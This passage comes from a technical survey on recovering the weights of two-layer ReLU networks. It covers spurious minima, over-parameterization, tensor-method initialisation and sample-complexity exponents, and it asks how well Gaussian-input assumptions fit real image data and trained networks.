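The smallest case is easy to check. Take two perpendicular target vectors with coefficients of 1, and two candidate unit vectors at an angle δ to each other. If the weights on the two losses are α and β, both positive, turning the candidates together can lower the objective to

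2αc + β(1 − |2c − 1| + 2c²), with c = cos²δ.

This expression increases with c, so the candidates can always improve until they are perpendicular and match the target.

Dropping orders 0 and 1 probably helps because the remaining orders don't depend on the signs of the weight vectors, so a candidate that ends up at −wᵢ has a correct direction. In the ReLU loss, −wᵢ gives the wrong order-1 term, which has 38 times the weight of the order-4 term. Ge and colleagues also report success with the activation |t|/2, which is the ReLU without its linear part.

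### Inside a false minimum

The failed runs suggested, but did not prove, that the squared error has false minima. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved this with computer assistance for targets with 6 to 20 perpendicular weight vectors and coefficients of 1. They used an exact formula for the population risk, so these minima are not caused by a shortage of examples.

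Their program ran gradient descent until the gradient almost vanished. It then verified, with guaranteed numerical precision, that the gradient was tiny, that the loss curved upward in every direction, and that the third derivatives were bounded. These facts imply that a true local minimum lies very close to the point the program found, within about a ten-millionth in the smallest case. The proof extends to any larger input dimension. In high dimensions it also covers nearly all targets of these sizes with random Gaussian weights, because their weight vectors are almost perpendicular.

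With six hidden units, three of 1,000 runs ended at a false minimum. At that minimum, five student units each lie about 18 degrees from a different target vector. The sixth is 140 degrees from the remaining target vector, w₁, so it points roughly the wrong way. The other five compensate by leaning toward w₁, and with them in those positions, any small turn of the sixth unit raises the error.

In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) found that this pattern is general. They sort the false minima into families by the number of student units that point away from their targets, and each family has its own level of loss. In *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Arjevani and Field use the problem's symmetry to study such families analytically for finite numbers of inputs and units.

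The compensation works well at low orders. The weights that Safran and Shamir print for the six-unit case let us calculate how much each tensor order contributes to the mean squared error of 0.050. Orders 0 to 2 together contribute only about 0.006, so the student has nearly matched these moments, but they cannot separate perpendicular hidden units. Most of the error comes from the higher orders that can separate them, with 0.019 from order 4 and the rest from orders above it.

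This student explains 97.5 percent of the variance in the target's output, which is 2.04. The best quadratic function explains almost as much, 96.7 percent, though it contains no information about the individual weight vectors. For larger targets, gradient descent ends in false minima far more often, but these minima predict better, with an error of about 1 percent of the variance. Ending in a false minimum therefore matters much more for parameter recovery than for prediction.

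### One or two extra hidden units

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of target size and student size, up to 20 units. The table shows how often it ended in a verified false minimum. The last column gives the average mean squared error at the false minima of students the same size as their target, as a share of the output's variance.

| Target units, k | Student with k units | k + 1 units | k + 2 units | Error at false minima |
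|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0 | 0 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0 | 1.3% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0 | 0.9% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0 | 0.9% |
| 20 | 94% | not tested | not tested | 1.0% |

Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent. One extra unit was almost always enough for a target of 10 units, but 49.1 percent of runs with one extra unit failed for a target of 19, so two extra units may not be enough for much larger targets.

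An extra unit helps because it lets the student split a badly placed unit. Replacing a unit with weight vector w by two units, each with weight vector w/2, leaves the output unchanged. Since the ReLU is convex, moving the two halves apart, to w/2 + u and w/2 − u, can only raise the output, and only for inputs near the boundary where w·x = 0. If the student's output is too low there on average, the split reduces the error. In the six-unit example, the output near the misdirected unit's boundary is too low, so the false minimum becomes a saddle point once the student has a seventh unit.

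Huang and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that slight over-parameterization, meaning a few more student units than target units, turns non-global minima into saddle points in this way. Some non-global minima remain, however. For a target of eight units and a student of nine, Safran and Shamir found one in which two student units both point away from the same target vector. Huang and colleagues simulated a 17-unit target from 10,000 starting points. With 19 student units, most runs ended near zero error, but they warn that families of minima with more misdirected units can persist.

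### Starting from a tensor estimate

Another way to avoid false minima is to start close to the target. In *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks* (2017), Zhong and colleagues use a tensor method to find approximate weights, then improve them by gradient descent on the squared error.

This works because the squared error curves upward in every direction from the target. If the weight vectors are perpendicular and the coefficients are 1, the second derivative of half the squared error at the target is at least 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.09, in every direction. This bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs or units. The squared error is therefore bowl-shaped within some distance of the target, and each step of gradient descent there reduces the remaining error by at least a fixed percentage.

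Gradient descent also benefits more from exact labels than the tensor method does. The tensor method estimates Hermite moments by averaging products that vary between examples even when the labels have no noise, so reducing the error in a moment by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many examples. In the squared-error gradient, each example's term is multiplied by the student's current error on that example, so the sampling noise shrinks as the student improves. The tensor method therefore only has to be precise enough to start gradient descent in the region around the true weights where it converges, and gradient descent can then reduce the remaining error.

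For smooth activations that scale like a power of their input, such as the squared ReLU, Zhong and colleagues prove that the number of examples needs to grow only linearly with d and log(1/ε), where ε is the error, and polynomially with k and the conditioning of the weights. Their gradient steps use fresh examples. Zhang and colleagues covered the ordinary ReLU with noisy labels in *Learning One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks via Gradient Descent* (2018). Their method reuses one set of examples, and its error shrinks geometrically until it reaches a floor set by the noise and the number of examples.

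Ge, Kuditipudi and colleagues combined the two approaches in their experiments on networks with several outputs. Their program first finds the output matrix A with a tensor decomposition, then holds A fixed and learns the hidden weights W by gradient descent. The decomposition repeats a numerical fitting routine ten times and keeps the best result, because single runs can be unstable.

W and A were random orthogonal matrices with either 10 or 32 rows and columns. The estimated weights had small errors once the number of examples was a few times the number of parameters, which is 200 for the smaller network and 2,048 for the larger. With 10,000 examples, the error per dimension stayed about the same as the size grew from 10 to 32. Even the simpler algorithm that the theorems describe reached a mean squared error close to zero in ten trials with 10,000 Gaussian examples.

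The noise tests used 10,000 examples and the smaller network. The prediction error rose almost exactly in step with the label noise, both for Gaussian inputs and for an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at (1, …, 1) and (−1, …, −1). With 20,000 examples from such a mixture, recovery was steady for moderate condition numbers and erratic for large ones, although the prediction error remained low.

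These sample sizes are far below the d¹³k³ in the theoretical bound, but they aren't directly comparable with those of single-output methods. Each example for the smaller network has ten labels, and most of the tests used perfectly conditioned weights.

### Fitting a tensor with too many terms

The effect of extra units is easier to analyse for a single tensor. Suppose a tensor of order ℓ in d dimensions is a sum of r rank-one terms, and we use gradient descent to fit it with m > r terms. *Beyond Lazy Training for Over-parameterized Tensor Decomposition* (2020) studies how large m must be.

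The number of terms needed depends on how far the terms move from their starting points during training. In lazy training they barely move, so the fitted tensor changes almost linearly with the parameters, and each term can contribute only about d independent directions of change. A symmetric tensor of order 4 with d = 100 has about 4.4 million distinct entries, so covering them all would take about 44,000 terms. The paper proves that, for a tensor of order ℓ, lazy training needs on the order of d^(ℓ−1) terms, even when the true tensor has low rank.

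If the terms can move further, a modified gradient descent finds an approximate fit with a number of terms that grows only as r^(2.5ℓ) log d. This number hardly depends on the dimension, but at order 4 it includes a factor of r¹⁰, so the theorem is useful only for very small r. The modifications are necessary to the proof because extra terms do not remove all false minima. At order 4, for instance, the paper constructs a tensor that six terms can fit exactly, but the six-term objective still has a false minimum with a loss of 3.

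In ReLU networks, extra units also mean that zero error doesn't determine the student's weights. For example, a student can reproduce one target unit with two parallel units whose coefficients are 0.3 and 0.7, or add pairs of units that cancel each other. *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024) therefore adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights, so that cancelling pairs increase the objective. The paper proves that once the loss falls below a threshold, gradient descent on this regularized objective captures the target's directions.

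The analysis still differs from ordinary training. It removes the order-0 and order-1 parts of the labels in advance, as Ge and colleagues did with their order-2 and order-4 objective, and in a middle stage it trains only the lengths of the weight vectors. It also assumes that the second-order moment contains information about the target.

### Which Hermite degrees set the number of examples

In the simplest case, the label depends on a single projection w·x. The label's information exponent p is the lowest degree above zero at which it has a nonzero Hermite coefficient. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* explains how p controls gradient descent on fresh examples.

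A random starting direction has an inner product of about 1/√d with w. The useful part of the gradient is proportional to that inner product raised to the power p − 1, which is about d^(−(p−1)/2). The random part of the gradient from a single example has length about √d, and averaging n examples reduces it to about √(d/n). The averaged gradient therefore points toward w more accurately than a random direction does only if n exceeds about d^(p−1), which is a million examples when d = 100 and p = 4.

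A single ReLU has p = 1, so its direction is easy to find. With many hidden units, the order-1 term gives only the weighted sum of the weight vectors. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) studies networks whose number of hidden units grows in proportion to the input dimension. The target network has random weights and coefficients all equal to 1, the student has the same width, and each training step uses one fresh example.

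They find that the student first learns the target's linear and quadratic parts. At this stage it knows the weights only up to a rotation, and no student unit resembles any particular target unit. Individual units begin to match much later, after a number of examples of order

kʳ/(log k)^(r−2),

where r is the first degree above 2 at which the activation's Hermite coefficient is not zero. For the ReLU r is 4, and for tanh it is 3. With the ReLU, going from 100 units and inputs to 200 of each multiplies the number of examples by about 12, although the number of weights only quadruples.

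Zhou, Barbier and Goldt derive this formula by assuming a distribution for the inner products between student and target weights, so it is an estimate rather than a theorem. They also find that learning the linear and quadratic parts first reduces gradient noise and makes the matching happen earlier by a constant factor.

Gradient descent thus needs the same fourth-order moment as the tensor methods to tell ReLU units apart. A learner that stops before its units match those of the target network can still predict well, because the linear and quadratic parts of the output account for most of its variance.

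### Using the same examples twice

Gradient descent on the population risk is a CSQ algorithm, but gradient descent that trains twice on the same examples is not. Suppose a student has one unit with weight vector θ and a smooth activation, and that its output is still close to zero. A step of size η on the example (x, y) adds roughly ηyσ′(θ·x)x to θ, apart from constants. A second step on the same example then contains the factor

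yσ′(θ·x + ηyσ′(θ·x)‖x‖²).

The label now appears inside a nonlinear function, so the second step contains terms in y², y³ and so on. With a fresh example, the new label would appear only as a multiplier. The effect is substantial even with a step size of order 1/d, because ‖x‖² is about d.

The generative exponent measures how much this can help. It is the lowest degree at which some function of the label, rather than the label itself, has a nonzero Hermite coefficient. For a label h₄(w·x), the information exponent is 4 but the generative exponent is 2. The table gives the resulting numbers of examples, omitting constants and logarithms.

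| Learner, for the label h₄(w·x) | Examples | At d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on fresh examples | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| CSQ lower bound | d² | 10,000 |
| SQ lower bound | d | 100 |

*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* cites proofs that gradient descent with reused batches learns any polynomial of one projection from about d examples. The paper's own algorithm, which deliberately perturbs the weights, matches the SQ lower bound for every generative exponent. For some labels, that bound is much larger than d. The label y = t²exp(−t²) with t = w·x has generative exponent 4, so the bound is d², and the number of examples needed in simulations grew at about that rate.

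*Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) shows that reusing examples also helps wide networks. The student's width and the number of examples both grow in proportion to the input dimension. The target is a sum of a fixed number of polynomials, each depending on the input's projection onto its own direction, and these directions are perpendicular. The student takes two gradient steps. If the second step uses fresh examples, the student can learn only directions in which the target has a linear part. If it reuses the first batch, the student can also learn others, provided the step sizes are large enough.

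The step sizes also limit how many directions can emerge. For a student with N units and step sizes proportional to N^α₁ and N^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2, the second step adds α₂/(1/2 − α₁) directions, rounded down. With α₂ = 0.4, it adds one direction when α₁ = 0.2 and four when α₁ = 0.4.

Reusing data therefore escapes the CSQ limits, but these results don't show that ordinary training learns the networks behind the CSQ lower bounds. In the planar family, many weight vectors lie close together in one plane, whereas Moniri and Hassani assume a few perpendicular directions. Reuse gives no advantage when the labels are 1 or −1, and it can't make the wave networks learnable in polynomial time if the lattice assumption holds.

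### What a wider student can show about generalization

A student network can have more units than the target without having more weights than training examples. Several of the studies use no fixed training set, so they cannot show why a network that could memorize its data would still predict well.

| Study | Student's width | Data | Can a generalization gap arise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safran and Shamir; Huang and colleagues | Equal to the target's or slightly larger | Exact averages over all inputs | No |
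| Zhou, Barbier and Goldt | Equal to the target's | One fresh example per step | No |
| *Beyond Lazy Training for Over-parameterized Tensor Decomposition* | Many more terms than the target | The exact tensor | No |
| Moniri and Hassani, reused batch | Proportional to the input dimension | One sample, used twice | Yes |

Safran and Shamir's simulations show that extra units make it easier to find a good predictor. They don't test for overfitting, because training directly minimizes the student's error on new inputs.

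Moniri and Hassani's design is closer to ordinary practice. The student has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, which gives it a million hidden weights, or a thousand for each of the 1,000 training examples. But they train those weights for only two steps, far too few to show what happens when training continues until the student fits every label.

Goel and colleagues trained a wide student almost that far, and it still predicted badly. But they designed their target to be hard, so the experiment doesn't show how wide students behave on easier targets.

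## How far real data and trained networks fit the assumptions

The theorems assume Gaussian inputs, labels from a small target network and, in most cases, well-spread weight vectors. Researchers can test the first assumption by replacing real images with Gaussian ones and seeing what changes. The other two are harder to test because nobody knows what target network, if any, produces real labels.

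### Replacing real data with Gaussian data

The usual test compares a learner's error on a real dataset with its error on Gaussian inputs that have the same mean and covariance. If the two errors match, only the mean and covariance of the inputs affect the error, a property called Gaussian universality.

Universality is most reliable for linear predictors trained on squared error. The average of (y − θ·x)² depends on the inputs only through the averages of yx and xxᵀ, so the inputs' higher moments do not enter it. *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (2021) gives this as the reason Gaussian theory predicts the error of ridge regression, a penalized form of least squares, on real data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the same theory failed for logistic regression, which uses a different loss. It worked when a generative network generated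 the images and a known rule assigned the labels.

Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) found a similar boundary in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*. They simulated 30 inputs, each with a two-peaked distribution. Gaussian replacements for these inputs predicted the error correctly when the loss was squared error, but not when it included some absolute error. They also trained a linear classifier to separate 3s and 6s from 4s and 7s in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance gave a clearly different accuracy.

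Projecting an image onto a typical direction adds up many weakly related pixels, so the result is close to normal. But training favours hidden units whose weights follow some structure in the data, and projections along those directions can be far from normal. The moment identity behind the tensor methods requires w·x to be Gaussian for the directions w that determine the labels.

A fourth-order moment can mislead a learner even when the inputs have the same mean and covariance as a standard Gaussian. Suppose the input coordinates are independent coin flips, +1 or −1. Then h₄(xⱼ) always equals (1 − 6 + 3)/√24, or about −0.41. If the target is a single ReLU with its weight spread over many coordinates, the average label is about 0.40, so the average of y·h₄(xⱼ) is about −0.16 for every coordinate j. The true signal, along the ReLU's weight vector w, is only about −0.08, so a learner that looked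 for the strongest direction would return a coordinate axis instead of w. Subtracting the average label first would fix this example, but not every departure from Gaussian inputs.

Some real data are close enough to Gaussian for a related theory to work. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) study kernel regression, which predicts a label by combining the training labels according to how similar their inputs are to the new one. They predicted its test error from just the covariance of the inputs and a Hermite expansion of the labels. The predictions were accurate on ImageNet (a large photograph collection), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-5m (synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10). The underlying approximation was less accurate on simpler data such as MNIST and tabular data, whose individual coordinates are less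 Gaussian.

Even on the image data, Karkada and colleagues had to make the Hermite polynomials orthogonal again on the actual sample, because small departures from Gaussianity break their orthogonality. Without this correction, averaging the label times each polynomial, as the tensor methods do, counts some contributions more than once. The corrected polynomials are enough for predicting test error, but they no longer turn each hidden unit into an exact tensor power of its weight vector.

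### Which statistics networks learn first

On Gaussian inputs, gradient descent learns the linear and quadratic parts of a wide target before it can distinguish the hidden units. Experiments on real images show a similar order. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on three imitations of it, then tested each trained network on real CIFAR-10 images.

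| Training images | What they preserve | Steps with the same test accuracy as training on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class | Mean and covariance of each class | About 50 |
| Images from one generative network per class | Also some higher-order statistics | About 1,000 |
| CIFAR-5m | More of the higher-order statistics | About 2,000 |

The Gaussian phase covers about the first 50 of roughly 78,000 training steps. At 128 images per step, that is about 6,400 images, less than one pass through the training set.

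These class statistics correspond to the moments that tensor methods use. If two equally common classes have labels 1 and −1, the average of y·g(x) is half the difference between the class averages of g. A difference in class means therefore appears in the first-order moment, and a difference in covariances appears in the second-order moment. But the imitation data are Gaussian only within each class, and a mixture of ten Gaussians is not Gaussian, so the theorems' assumption doesn't hold even for the first 50 steps.

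Refinetti and colleagues worked out the mechanism for a single unit that learns to separate two rectangular clouds of points. Its weight vector first turns toward the difference between the class means, then adjusts for the covariance within the classes. Finally, fourth-order statistics push it toward the boundary that separates the clouds perfectly. In deep networks they could only test whether learning followed the same order. It did in several convolutional networks, a vision transformer, and a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet. Since the pretrained ResNet18 also showed this order, small random starting weights are not its only cause.

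Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on real images and tested them on altered ones. They changed images from one class as little as possible to make their mean and covariance match those of another class. After about 1,000 of 65,536 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40 percent of the altered CIFAR-10 images to the other class, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Later in training, the networks often did so less than 10 percent of the time.

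Belrose and colleagues also extended the result to text by proving that the frequencies of short token sequences are moments of the vectors that represent the tokens. They tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on artificial text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single tokens or token pairs. The models' loss on this text reached a low point between 64 and 256 training steps, rose until about 1,000 steps, and then fell again. The researchers attribute the second fall to the models learning to infer a text's statistics while reading it.

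*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) finds the same learning order in image generators, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats it as established. The cause of this order is less certain. *Position* (2026) suggests that networks may simply learn the most frequent patterns first, and that in natural data low-order statistics happen to describe these patterns.

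The learning order depends on input variance as well as polynomial degree. In Karkada and colleagues' formula, a Hermite polynomial's priority is a coefficient set by its degree, multiplied by the input variance along each direction it uses, once for each time the direction appears. If each extra degree divides the coefficient by ten, a cubic function of a direction with variance 1 has ten times the priority of a linear function of a direction with variance 0.001. The formula also predicted how long three-layer ReLU networks took to learn such polynomials on CIFAR-5m images.

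Unequal variances may explain why networks learn higher-order structure from images so quickly. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) split images into waves. For image patches whose statistics are the same at every position, the waves' amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and their phases contain the higher-order structure. A network learning to distinguish cotton from lace used amplitudes first and phases later. But when the N input coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance and only the phases differ between classes, Ricci and colleagues prove that a single unit trained on fresh examples needs more than about N³ examples, which is about 17 million for patches of 16 × 16 pixels.

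The networks that Ricci and colleagues trained learned to classify real textures quickly. Setting all the Fourier amplitudes to one slowed learning considerably. Learning was fast again when both classes had the same natural amplitudes, even though the amplitudes then contained no information about the class. The effect also appeared on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In natural images, a few low-frequency waves have most of the variance, which amplifies any higher-order signal they carry. Ricci and colleagues conjecture, without a full proof, that this reduces the number of examples needed from about N³ to nearly N.

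Whitening the inputs, the standard first step when their covariance is known, removes the differences in variance between directions. In this respect, the theorems' inputs are harder to learn from than real images.

### Networks can also fit random labels

The order of learning describes how training starts, but it doesn't explain why a network that eventually fits every training label still predicts new ones. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues drew attention to this problem in their 2017 paper *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, in which they trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. As Belrose and colleagues note, deep networks can fit such labels perfectly. With ten equally likely classes, any predictor gets 10 percent of new random labels right on average, so a network with no training errors has a generalization gap of 90 percentage points.

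The same kind of network generalizes well when the labels are real. An explanation based only on the architecture, the number of weights and the inputs would apply equally to both cases, so a complete explanation must also refer to some structure in the labels. Real labels do not guarantee generalization, however. Belrose and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment that deliberately trained networks to zero training loss while their test predictions were no better than random. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) summarizes the large body of later research on which solutions gradient descent tends to find among the many that fit the data.

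Random labels also clarify what Gaussian inputs leave out. *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels* (2022) shows that Gaussian theory predicts the training loss of linear models on real images with random labels remarkably well. With n examples, d coordinates and labels of 1 or −1, half the mean squared error is

½(1 − d/n) when n > d, and zero otherwise.

A linear model can thus fit random labels exactly until the examples outnumber the coordinates. *Are Gaussian data all you need?* (2023) extends the agreement with Gaussian theory to labels from a random rule unrelated to the structure of the data, but finds that the test error need not follow the theory. Gaussian theory failed for logistic regression on CIFAR-10 with the real labels. A Gaussian model of the inputs can therefore predict how well a linear model fits noise but miss the link between labels and image structure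 that real generalization may depend on.

The recovery theorems depend on structure in the labels. If the labels average to zero for every input, every Hermite moment is zero and there is no tensor to decompose. The theorems exclude this case by assuming that a small target network produced the labels. They also require enough data to prevent memorization. In the earlier example with 10,000 weights, the theorem of Ge and colleagues needed at least about 92,000 examples. A linear model with the same numbers of parameters and examples would explain only about 11 percent of the variance of random labels.

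The theorems assume that the labels follow a small network, which is the property an explanation of generalization would have to account for. They are therefore consistent with the random-label experiment, but they do not show why the labels of photographs should follow such a network. The second theorem of Janzamin and colleagues drops the target network but requires a very smooth label function instead.

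### What trained weights look like

Many of the weights in trained networks are neither random nor well spread. Xu and colleagues review condensation, in which units in the same layer gather into groups with nearly the same weight direction. In one experiment, a network with a single convolutional layer was trained on MNIST with 32 filters of nine weights each. When the network had fitted all the training examples, the filters pointed in roughly two opposite directions, and test accuracy was 97.6 percent. But the starting weights had a standard deviation of only about 10⁻⁸, far below common defaults. In a standard ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, condensation was clear in the last convolutional layer and much weaker in the first.

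How strongly the weights condense depends on how the network is trained. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) studies networks with one hidden ReLU layer and large starting weights, trained with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights. These networks fit the data first, and their weight vectors line up only later. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) instead measures redundancy by reconstructing a layer's full output from some of its units. On CIFAR-10, it finds redundant units only in networks trained with weight decay, and it suggests that most ImageNet networks do not have them.

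Other measurements bear on the assumption of random weights. *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that the distribution of trained weights differs markedly from that of the starting weights, and that the difference roughly doubles from each layer to the next. In *DOCS*, Min and Wang (2025) found similar weight vectors in neighbouring layers of large language models. They also say that trained weight matrices may remain close to orthogonal, but they cite earlier work for this, and their own index compares different layers, not units within the same layer.

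Near-duplicate neurons in a target network would be a serious problem for a recovery algorithm, because the number of examples it needs rises steeply as two weight vectors approach each other. Borsoi and colleagues also note that the strongest guarantees for decomposing noisy tensors by power iteration require nearly orthogonal vectors. Exact duplicates are harmless, because ReLUs without biases can be merged into one if their weight vectors point in the same direction.

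However, the theorems constrain the target's weights, while these studies measure those of a trained student. The student's weights can differ from the target's even when it predicts perfectly, because it can represent one target unit with several parallel units. In additional experiments with known targets, *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* finds that the trained weights gather in more directions than the target has. We therefore can't infer from condensed weights on ImageNet that an underlying target is badly conditioned, or from well-spread weights that it is well conditioned. The measurements apply directly only when the trained network is itself the target, as when someone tries to copy its weights by observing its outputs.

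### The dispute over solvable models

Researchers disagree about how much a model with such assumptions can explain. Karkada and colleagues present their results as evidence that a theory can link the structure of a real dataset to test error. Refinetti and colleagues used a solvable single-unit model to explain an order of learning that they then found in deep networks. Zhao defends this approach more generally, arguing that each theory of deep learning identifies a real mechanism under its own restrictive assumptions.

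The criticism comes largely from people who build such models. Karkada and colleagues call the need for theory that works on real datasets the "elephant in the room" of much deep learning theory. Ricci and colleagues object that earlier solvable models omitted basic properties of images, such as their unequal variances. *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* (2026) finds that networks learn moments in sequence on both synthetic and real data, but concludes that its results highlight the limits of Gaussian assumptions. The random-label experiment supports a stronger objection, that assuming a small target network removes what needs explaining.

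Networks still learn low-order statistics first when real images replace Gaussian ones, so the solvable models do seem to have isolated a real mechanism there. The N³ delay does not persist, because it depends on equal variances, which images don't have. No comparable test exists for the assumption of a target network, because without that network there are no weights for a recovery theorem to recover.
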